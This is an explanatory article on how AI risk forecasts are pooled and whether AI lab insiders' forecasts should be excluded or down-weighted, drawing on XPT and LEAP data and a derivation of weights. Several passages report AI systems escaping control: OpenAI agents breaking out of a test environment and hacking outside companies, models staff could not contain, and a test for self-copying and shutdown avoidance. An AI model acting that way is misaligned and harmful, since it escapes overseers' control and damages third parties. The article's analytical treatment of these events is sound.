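# Excluding or down-weighting AI lab insiders in pooled forecasts of AI risk

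## How AI risk forecasts are pooled and what insiders bring to the pool

A forecast of AI risk is a probability that someone assigns to a harmful event, such as an AI system killing a large part of humanity before 2100. Past frequencies are almost no guide to such events, so the usual way to get a number is to ask many people and combine their answers. Their forecasts form the pool, and the combined number is the pooled forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two well-known exercises of this kind: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that began in 2025.

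Some of the people who know most about AI systems work for the companies that build them and have used models the public has not seen. Many also own shares in those companies, and a forecast that governments take seriously could change the shares' value. Whoever runs the pool has to decide whether to give their forecasts the same weight as everyone else's.

An insider is a forecaster who works for, or holds a financial stake in, a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. An outsider is a forecaster with neither. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject of the forecast and may be an insider or an outsider. For example, a university professor of machine learning with no lab shares is an outsider, and an OpenAI engineer is an insider. An OpenAI accountant is an insider but not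 a domain expert. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Most superforecasters are outsiders, but one who takes a job at a lab becomes an insider.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast expresses a degree of belief, and evidence should move it by a definite amount. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people who have the disease as in people who don't. A positive test should raise a patient's probability of having the disease from 0.1% to about 1%.

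The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 2%. They score 0.01 and 0.0004 respectively if the event does not happen, and 0.81 and 0.9604 if it does. A single question is therefore weak evidence of who forecasts better, since the forecaster who said 2% scores better whenever the event does not happen, whether their reasons were good or bad.

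Over many questions, however, if such events happen one time in ten, the forecaster who says 10% does better, averaging 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while the one who says 2% averages 0.0964. In general, saying *r* when the true probability is *p* adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected score, so forecasters who care only about their score do best by reporting exactly what they believe. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a scoring rule with this property proper. The property is less useful on questions about human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive a score if extinction happened.

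### Three ways to combine ten forecasts

An invented example shows how much the treatment of insiders can matter. Ten people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe within a fixed period. The seven outsiders say 5, 8, 10, 10, 12, 15 and 20%, and the three insiders say 2, 3 and 4%. A government has set a trigger of 10%, meaning that some action follows if the pooled forecast passes that level.

The simplest pooled forecast is the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when the number of answers is even.

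The third common method averages forecasts as log-odds. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of that ratio. The pooler converts each forecast to log-odds, averages them, and converts the average *L* back to a probability with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). Log-odds are used because the same gap in probability can reflect very different amounts of disagreement. Forecasts of 1% and 2% differ by about a factor of two in odds, while forecasts of 50% and 51% have nearly the same odds, so the first gap is much larger on the log-odds scale.

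At half weight, each insider counts as half a forecaster, so the mean is (80 + 0.5 × 9) / (7 + 0.5 × 3), or 9.9%.

| Method | Everyone, equal weight | Insiders at half weight | Outsiders only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 8.9% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Median | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Average of log-odds | 7.3% | 8.5% | 10.6% |

With the mean, the trigger fires if the government excludes the insiders but not if it includes them, even at half weight. The mean passes 10% once each insider's weight drops below 10/21, or about 0.48, so a weight of 0.45 would trigger action but 0.5 would not. With the median, the outsiders' pooled forecast is exactly 10%, so whether excluding the insiders triggers action depends on whether the rule was written as "above 10%" or "10% or more".

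The methods also differ in how much one extreme answer moves the result. If the lowest insider said 0.01% instead of 2%, the mean would fall only from 8.9% to 8.7%, and the median would not move, but the average of log-odds would fall from 7.3% to 4.4%. The mean is more sensitive to a very high answer. If the highest outsider said 90% instead of 20%, the mean would rise to 15.9% and the average of log-odds to 10.1%. A panel worried about insiders pushing the forecast down therefore has a reason to be wary of averaging log-odds.

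### Information, stake and selection

Insiders may give different answers from outsiders for three reasons, and each calls for its own correction.

The first thing insiders bring to the pool is private information. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An outsider who forecasts from released products is working from old evidence. The sensible response is to get the insiders' information into the pool, either by giving their forecasts more weight or by having them share what they know.

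An insider's information advantage can expire quickly. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Before that day, OpenAI staff who knew of the escape had a large advantage on any question about loss of control. Afterwards, every forecaster could read about it. It is also easy to count the same information twice when pooling forecasts. Neyman warns that several medical tests may go wrong together, so a patient who treats them as independent will update too far. Likewise, three insiders from one lab who have all read the same internal evaluation are not independent sources, and averaging their forecasts will not remove an error that comes from that evaluation.

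The second reason is insiders' stake, which includes their salaries, their careers and the laws their employer may face, but shares are the easiest part to measure. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* that when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its employees' options and other equity were worth close to $250 billion at the offering price. The company had about 5,300 employees, and Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 of them held more than $10 million each.

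A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honest reporting when the forecaster has a stake in the decision that the forecast informs. Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the forecast chance of rain passes a threshold, in which case she will rent a banquet hall from a relative of the weather forecaster. If the threshold is 30% and the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 25%, reporting 31% adds 0.06², or 0.0036, to his expected Brier score. If the mayor docks him $1,000 per point, he loses $3.60 on average, so any larger kickback makes lying profitable.

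The mayor's threshold is a trigger, and the ten-person pool has the same weakness. Suppose the three insiders privately put the risk at 8%. If they all report 8%, the mean is 10.4% and the trigger fires. If one of them reports 3% instead, the mean is 9.9% and the trigger does not fire. Misreporting worsens that insider's expected Brier score by 0.0025.

Boutilier's remedy is a "compensation rule", a payment that, added to whatever the expert gains from the decision, makes honest reporting the expert's best choice again. The decision maker must know how much the expert stands to gain. If they know this only partly, Boutilier can only limit how far the expert's report will stray from what the expert believes. A forecasting prize is unlikely to offset holdings of $10 million, although only the part of those holdings that depends on the trigger matters, and that part may be small. The rule also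 doesn't correct for an insider who sincerely believes a convenient number, because that insider's honest report would still be biased.

The third reason is selection, because people choose whether to join a lab and whether to stay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which would tend to fill it with people who take the danger seriously. But he also writes that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Someone who is sure that AI can't be built safely has good reason not to apply. Selection may therefore raise insiders' forecasts relative to the general public's and lower them relative to those of people who refused to join.

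Taking away an employee's shares would not help with this, and neither would adding fifty more employees from the same firm to the pool. A better check is to ask people who saw similar evidence and chose differently, such as those who turned down a job or resigned.

### Which way the stake pushes

A financial stake in a lab can push forecasts up or down, so a panel cannot correct for it simply by adjusting them upward. On a question about capabilities, such as whether AI will do most office work by 2030, a shareholder has a reason to forecast high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was advertising a $30 trillion market to investors as it prepared to list. On a question about catastrophe, the same shareholder has a reason to forecast low, since alarm invites regulation and delay. But critics of the labs also suspect insiders of stressing the danger because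 frightening technology sounds valuable, or because they want rules that suit them.

Events in the summer and fall of 2026 offered support for both readings. On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They explained that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (text reprinted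 by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The letter may reveal private information, since over a thousand people who work close to the models think the world may need a way to slow AI development. It may also reflect commercial interest, because a limit that binds every company hurts the leaders less than a limit they impose on themselves, and it may hold back the firms that are catching up. The letter alone doesn't show which reading is right, because employees could have signed it out of either worry or self-interest.

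The charge became explicit in November, when Amodei proposed legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators placed inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reasoning that "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", which implies that small companies cannot. In September, Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's advocacy already drew charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

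Sacks's argument is plausible about who would bear the costs, but it is weak evidence about motive. VandeHei and Allen also report that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, which would be odd if the danger were only a talking point. However, a company can believe in a danger and also profit from the rules against it.

In Boutilier's model, an expert has a stake in the decision that follows a forecast, not in the forecast itself. Whether insiders in a pool gain or lose from a high forecast therefore depends on what it triggers. If a forecast above 10% leads to an expensive licensing scheme, an employee of a large lab might quietly welcome it and an employee of a start-up would dread it, though both are insiders. If it leads to a halt in training, both lose. The insiders in the ten-person example gave low forecasts,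 but excluding insiders can also remove a warning. Had the three said 20, 25 and 30%, the mean of all ten forecasts would be 15.5%, and leaving them out would lower it to 11.4%.

### Two people near the line

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the labs were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills, evidently expecting people to mistake a warning of extinction for advertising. David Sacks nevertheless suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

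A former employee with no shares is an outsider. Coxon does not quite qualify, because he still has equity in OpenAI, where he worked before. If he sold it, he would become an outsider with the same knowledge and the same history of joining and leaving two labs. Because the definition depends only on job and financial stake, a panel that excludes insiders will still contain some inside information and some selection effects from who joins and leaves labs.

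Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Replying to Coxon's resignation, he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both remarks. Hubinger is an insider because Anthropic employs him, and the claim that he is speaking against his employer's interest is a weak reason to make an exception for him. Sacks would deny that claim, and a panel that admits insiders when it finds their answers brave has begun to select people for what they predict.

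The definition also needs a minimum financial stake. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and now Anthropic trade publicly, so under a strict reading, anyone with a broad index fund would be an insider. A panel could reasonably ignore holdings that are a trivial share of a person's wealth, as long as it sets the limit before seeing any answers.

### Five treatments

- Exclusion gives insiders' forecasts no weight in the pooled forecast.
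- Down-weighting gives them less weight than outsiders' forecasts, but more than none.
- Track-record weighting sets everyone's weight by accuracy on questions that have already resolved, whoever employs them.
- Separate reporting publishes the insiders' and the outsiders' pooled forecasts side by side.
- Under the informant approach, insiders supply facts and arguments, and only outsiders forecast.

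In the ten-person pool, excluding the insiders gives a mean of 11.4%, and halving their weight gives 9.9%. Reporting the groups separately gives means of 3% for the insiders and 11.4% for the outsiders, and whoever wrote the trigger must then say which mean counts. The other two treatments need information beyond the ten forecasts. One needs a history of scored forecasts, and the other needs whatever the three insiders know that led them to answer 2, 3 and 4%.

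## The gap between domain experts and superforecasters

The clearest evidence that AI experts and superforecasters disagree about AI risk comes from the XPT, where the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century more than five times as high as the superforecasters did. The gap could mean that the experts' jobs have distorted their judgment, which would be a reason to discount insiders, but that depends on who the experts were and why the two groups disagreed.

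### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 80 experts on a particular risk and 89 superforecasters. Some accounts swap the two numbers, including a post on the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute. But the post's table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so 89 must be the number of superforecasters.

All participants forecast the chance of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear war and other sources. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and a research director at the institute, describes the procedure in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants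 first forecast alone, then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

The organizers paid for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organizers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule to reward accuracy on questions that resolve soon.

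A bonus for being right about 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so for the long-run questions the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's answers. Participants gave their own belief and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organizers rewarded only the two predictions. The idea is that forecasters can best predict what careful people will conclude by thinking the question through carefully themselves.

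Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on short-run questions with three groups of 500 members of the public. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching a set of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one.

Reciprocal scoring depends heavily on whose answers people have to predict. Karger gives the example of a forecaster who must match a random person in New York on a complex topic and might do best by answering 50%. The method also works poorly for people with private information. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the superforecasters' median. An AI engineer who believes a risk is 20%, but expects the superforecasters to say 2%, earns the most by writing 2%, so her paid answer leaves out what she knows about the risk. The XPT did capture such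 knowledge, because participants also stated their own beliefs. The headline medians come from those beliefs, but the XPT did not reward their accuracy.

### The forecasts for AI

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. These are the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
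| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts' median is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times the superforecasters', but the difference is only 0.02 percentage points. Karger says the better measure depends on the use. Someone who multiplies the probability of a disaster by the harm it would cause should care about the ratio, while someone who wants to keep a risk below 5% should care about percentage points.

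The gap is large enough for the mix of people in a pool to determine the result. If each of the 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who answered the catastrophe question had given their group's median for 2100, the mean of all 118 forecasts would be 4.6%, because three quarters of the forecasters are superforecasters. Giving each group equal weight would raise it to 7.1%. If action were triggered at 5%, equal weighting would trigger it and the simple mean would not, even without any adjustment for who works for a lab.

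Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both groups could be too high or both too low. He would rather analysts work through a decision using each group's number and check whether the answer changes. Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether faster science is worth its risks, and found that much depended on which group's number he used. If the answer changes, Karger thinks the analyst should be less confident in it.

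Despite their different probabilities, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the post-tournament survey, when they divided $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

### How little the groups moved

In the first, private round, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

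Karger puts little weight even on that movement. News during those months may have moved the experts as much as their opponents' arguments did. The usual test of statistical significance also assumes independent forecasts, but people who debate in teams don't forecast independently. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

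One reply was that people had covered too many topics to argue properly about any of them. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore ran a project on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI, as they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them regard AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity.

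Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and summarized each other's arguments. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not what had changed their forecasts.

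The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds, and most of these were due to resolve by 2030. For each crux, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and said what they would then believe about the risk. Based on these estimates, one of the best cruxes would close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%.

One strong crux was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics said that such a finding would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave the finding only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, their current forecast must be the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. If *x* is their forecast without such a finding, then 0.1%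 = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*, so *x* is about 0.09%. The skeptics therefore expected that by 2030 they would most likely have lowered their forecast by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

The gap between the two sides could still narrow a lot by 2030. Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, and several surprises together could change their forecasts much more. The 5% figure also assumes that people know how they would react to news, and Karger calls whether they do an open research question.

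### Five explanations

The experts may know more about AI. Karger accepts that when a field moves fast, people at its frontier may see things that a good generalist misses. In 2022, the median expert expected the largest training run by 2024 to cost $65 million, and the median superforecaster expected $35 million. By 2024, Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low, the superforecasters' more so. But on most questions about AI progress, the groups were much closer than they were on risk. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* puts the two groups about level in accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

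A survey after the tournament helps show how much the disagreement depends on what AI will be able to do. Respondents' median forecasts of extinction by 2100 had been 2% for the experts and 0.225% for the superforecasters, a ratio of about nine. Hadshar reports that the medians rose to 6% and 1%, a ratio of six, when respondents were told to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070. The medians were 3% and 1%, a ratio of three, when respondents were told instead to assume that AI would by then have pushed world output in a single year at least 15% above its previous peak.

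Differing views of economic growth therefore seem to explain much of the gap. In the main tournament, the experts put the chance of a year of such growth before 2100 at 25%, and the superforecasters put it at 2 to 3%. The ratios are rough, because only 23 experts answered the later questions and those questions left extinction undefined. On those figures, the experts still saw more danger than the superforecasters did in the same hypothetical scenario.

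People who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so many experts on AI risk will have been worried before they knew much about it. The XPT's experts also volunteered for a four-month project, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger acknowledges that they had closer ties to the movement than experts in general and may have been younger.

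Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three of them told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than the rest. Some of the most alarmed experts, meanwhile, may have been too busy working on the danger to spend 50 hours forecasting it. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger. Participants who feared AI were also likely to fear pandemics and nuclear war. One cause may be a general belief that the world is fragile, which people could hold before they enter a field. But AI could also make the other dangers worse, in which case the correlation would be reasonable.

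Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions where base rates are useful. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps than the skeptics, who wanted demonstrations.

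The XPT's results on natural disasters such as asteroid strikes fit this explanation well. These disasters have a long record, and both groups put the chance that they cause extinction by 2100 at about 0.004%. That agreement also counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every small probability. On nuclear war, where there is much less history to go on, the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.5% and the superforecasters put it at 0.07%.

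Agreement on base rates doesn't tell us who is right about AI, since the dispute is over whether the past is a good guide to it. A commenter on the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to offer a theory, so the concerned group may make long arguments because their position requires them, not because they prefer them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that people who work on AI safety have a personal reason to believe theirs, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. Someone can have that motive without working at a lab or owning shares in one.

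**Question wording.** The organizers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between those of the experts and the superforecasters. The organizers then asked again, this time giving eight or ten known probabilities of rare events for comparison. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The first of these is a drop by a factor of 750,000, although respondents had been given no new information about the dangers.

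The lower answers are not necessarily better. When the organizers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people picked the smallest one that remained, perhaps to say that the risk was very low. The second version also asked for odds instead of percentages, which may itself have affected the answers. The organizers had not run the experiment on experts or superforecasters when Karger described it.

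The questions' wording is a good reason to doubt the absolute level of all these forecasts, but it is a weaker explanation of the gap. Experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, so the wording can explain their disagreement only if it affected them differently. It may have, since superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. Experts may also have been more willing to stay near the seven earlier estimates listed in the tournament's background material on AI, four of which were exactly 5%.

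**Thin engagement.** The adversarial collaboration is fairly good evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they never properly listened to each other. Its participants worked for weeks and could restate their opponents' arguments, yet barely changed their forecasts. Karger, who read the groups' debates as they happened, did think that some sounded like two ten-year-olds arguing, though he thought others were excellent. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher, and the discussion would go no further.

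The reciprocal scores are a weak basis for choosing between the groups. People who were better at predicting others' answers did give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters, and even the experts' figure was below the median for superforecasters as a whole. But only five experts scored that well. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may show only that they belong to a small community and talk a lot. The two groups were equally good at predicting the experts.

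Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were, and that their forecasts were extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. They see this as a sign that people look for evidence to support what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. The second finding can also be explained without bias. Someone who expects AI progress to speed up, and much stronger systems to bring the danger, should make ordinary forecasts for next year and alarming ones for 2100.

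### Why the gap is not evidence about insiders

The first problem with inferring insider bias from this gap is that the experts included people outside the labs. Of the 80 experts, 32 were AI experts. The organizers had looked for people in universities, think tanks and companies, and grouped them by subject. The published medians combine all the AI experts, so they don't separate lab engineers from outsiders such as professors or charity researchers with no stake in a lab. A panel that used the XPT to justify discounting "experts" would also discount those outsiders.

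The direction of the gap also complicates the inference. The usual worry is that insiders play down catastrophe to protect their employers from regulation, but the AI experts gave higher forecasts than the superforecasters. The insiders among them may still have given low answers while the others gave high ones. Suppose that six of the 30 AI experts worked for labs and all answered below the median. Without them, the median would move up three places in the original ranking, from between the 15th and 16th answers to between the 18th and 19th. Removing the biased insiders would then widen the gap with the superforecasters. If the six had instead exaggerated the danger, removing them would narrow it. A panel cannot tell from the size of the gap which of these happened, or whether the insiders differed from the other experts at all.

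Measuring how working for a lab affects forecasts requires comparing people who have similar knowledge of AI but different employers, such as machine learning researchers at OpenAI and at universities. Even then, private information could explain part of the difference in their forecasts. Superforecasters are a poor comparison group because they differ from lab employees in knowledge, habits, social circle and financial interest.

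### The 2026 risk wave

In more recent LEAP forecasts, experts are not uniformly more alarmed than superforecasters. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2035. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

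The two groups are in the opposite order from the XPT, but the questions are very different. A catastrophe in the XPT would kill more than 800 million people, while 50 deaths are enough for a major harm event. Someone can be nearly sure that AI will cause a deadly accident in the next quarter century and still think it almost impossible that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The groups in the XPT also differed most on the most extreme outcomes. The 2026 figures show that superforecasters are willing to forecast harm from AI when it resembles past events, such as infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, which were the causes forecasters mentioned most.

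The institute asked for forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median forecast was 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. This fivefold difference is almost as large as the one between experts and superforecasters in 2022.

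The 2026 experts' median is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave, even in the rapid scenario, and in the slow scenario it is close to the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%. Both exercises used the same threshold of 10% of humanity within five years. Some experts may have changed their minds, and asking about scenarios may have changed the numbers. But the panels also contained different people, and after the XPT Karger said that he wanted to recruit experts from a well-defined population next time. If insiders had been judged by their distance from the expert median, one who said 7% would have seemed complacent compared with the 2022 experts but alarmist compared with the 2026 median for slow progress.

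## How much weight an informed but biased forecaster deserves

The XPT's results don't show how biased the insiders are, but a panel can calculate how large their bias would have to be for excluding them to make the pooled forecast more accurate. That threshold depends on how much insiders know that outsiders don't, and on how wrong the outsiders are likely to be on their own.

The calculation assumes that insiders honestly report what they believe, even if their jobs have skewed those beliefs. It doesn't cover insiders who adjust their answers to shift the pooled forecast.

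### Deriving the weight

A pooled forecast can give weight w to the insiders' average forecast and 1 − w to the outsiders', with both averages taken in log-odds. The best w minimizes the pooled forecast's expected squared error.

Error here means the distance, in log-odds, from the forecast that someone with all the pool members' information would make. It can't mean distance from the outcome, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and neither result has finite log-odds. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) uses the same benchmark and calls this imaginary person the "omniscient expert".

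Four quantities determine the answer:

- Sₒ is the variance of the outsiders' error, meaning the average squared error of their average forecast. Assume that the outsiders have no bias, so their errors cancel out over many questions.
- Sᵢ is the variance of the insiders' error, leaving bias aside.
- B is the insiders' mean squared bias. It equals 1 if they are always 1 too low in log-odds, and also if they are equally likely to be 1 too low or 1 too high.
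- c is the covariance of the two groups' errors, which measures how far they go wrong together. It is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if, for example, both groups trust the same misleading study.

Assume also that the insiders' bias is independent of the other errors. The pooled forecast's error is then (1 − w) times the outsiders' error, plus w times the sum of the insiders' bias and their other error. Squaring this and taking the average gives the expected squared error:

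(1 − w)²Sₒ + w²(Sᵢ + B) + 2w(1 − w)c

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is −2(1 − w)Sₒ + 2w(Sᵢ + B) + 2(1 − 2w)c, and setting the slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom of the curve:

w* = (Sₒ − c) / (Sᵢ + B + Sₒ − 2c)

Without B, this is the rule from Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in 2010). The paper combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and got a lower mean squared error than either set alone. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) notes that the rule assumes unbiased forecasts and constant error variances. Adding B removes the assumption that insiders' forecasts are unbiased.

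The numerator, Sₒ − c, is the part of the outsiders' error that the insiders can help correct. The denominator is the expected squared gap between the two groups' averages. A panel can observe that gap without knowing the truth, which is useful when nobody knows B.

### When exclusion is more accurate

A larger bias lowers w* but can't bring it to zero. The weight is zero only if c equals Sₒ. If c exceeds Sₒ, the weight is negative, and a panel that doesn't allow negative weights should use zero.

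The covariance c can reach Sₒ only if insiders make all the outsiders' mistakes, and possibly others of their own, and so add no information. Because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two typical errors, this also requires Sᵢ to be at least as large as Sₒ. So if insiders would be more accurate than outsiders without their bias, the best weight for them is above zero, however biased they are. Clemen (1989) writes in *Combining forecasts* that someone who already has Forecast A should ask, "how much additional information can I get from Forecast B?" Excluding insiders completely is the most accurate choice only if their forecasts add no information to the outsiders'.

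But the best weight may be tiny, and a panel that gives insiders much more than that can do worse than one that excludes them. Excluding them gives an expected squared error of Sₒ. Including them at weight w changes this by w² times the denominator of w*, minus 2w(Sₒ − c), which reduces the error only if w is below 2w*.

### A worked example

Suppose Sₒ = 1, which means the outsiders' average is typically off by 1 in log-odds, or a factor of 2.7 in the odds. If the ideal forecast were 10%, their average would typically be about 4% or 23%. Let Sᵢ = 0.36, which means the insiders' typical error apart from bias is 0.6. Let c = 0.2, which makes the correlation between the two groups' errors one third. Then w* = 0.8 / (0.96 + B).

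The table shows the results for different sizes of bias. The last column gives the expected squared error if insiders have 30% of the weight, their share of the ten-person pool. Excluding them always gives an error of 1.

| Typical bias in log-odds | As a factor in the odds | Best weight, w* | Inclusion beats exclusion at | Squared error at 30% weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.83 | any weight | 0.61 |
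| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.66 | any weight | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.41 | weights below 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.16 | weights below 0.32 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.08 | weights below 0.16 | 1.42 |

Three insiders among ten forecasters deserve more than their 30% head-count share if their typical bias is 1 in log-odds, but if it is 3, giving them that share is worse than excluding them. A 30% weight breaks even with exclusion at a bias of about 2.1, or a factor of eight in the odds. A bias that large would lead an insider who ought to say 10% to say about 1.4%.

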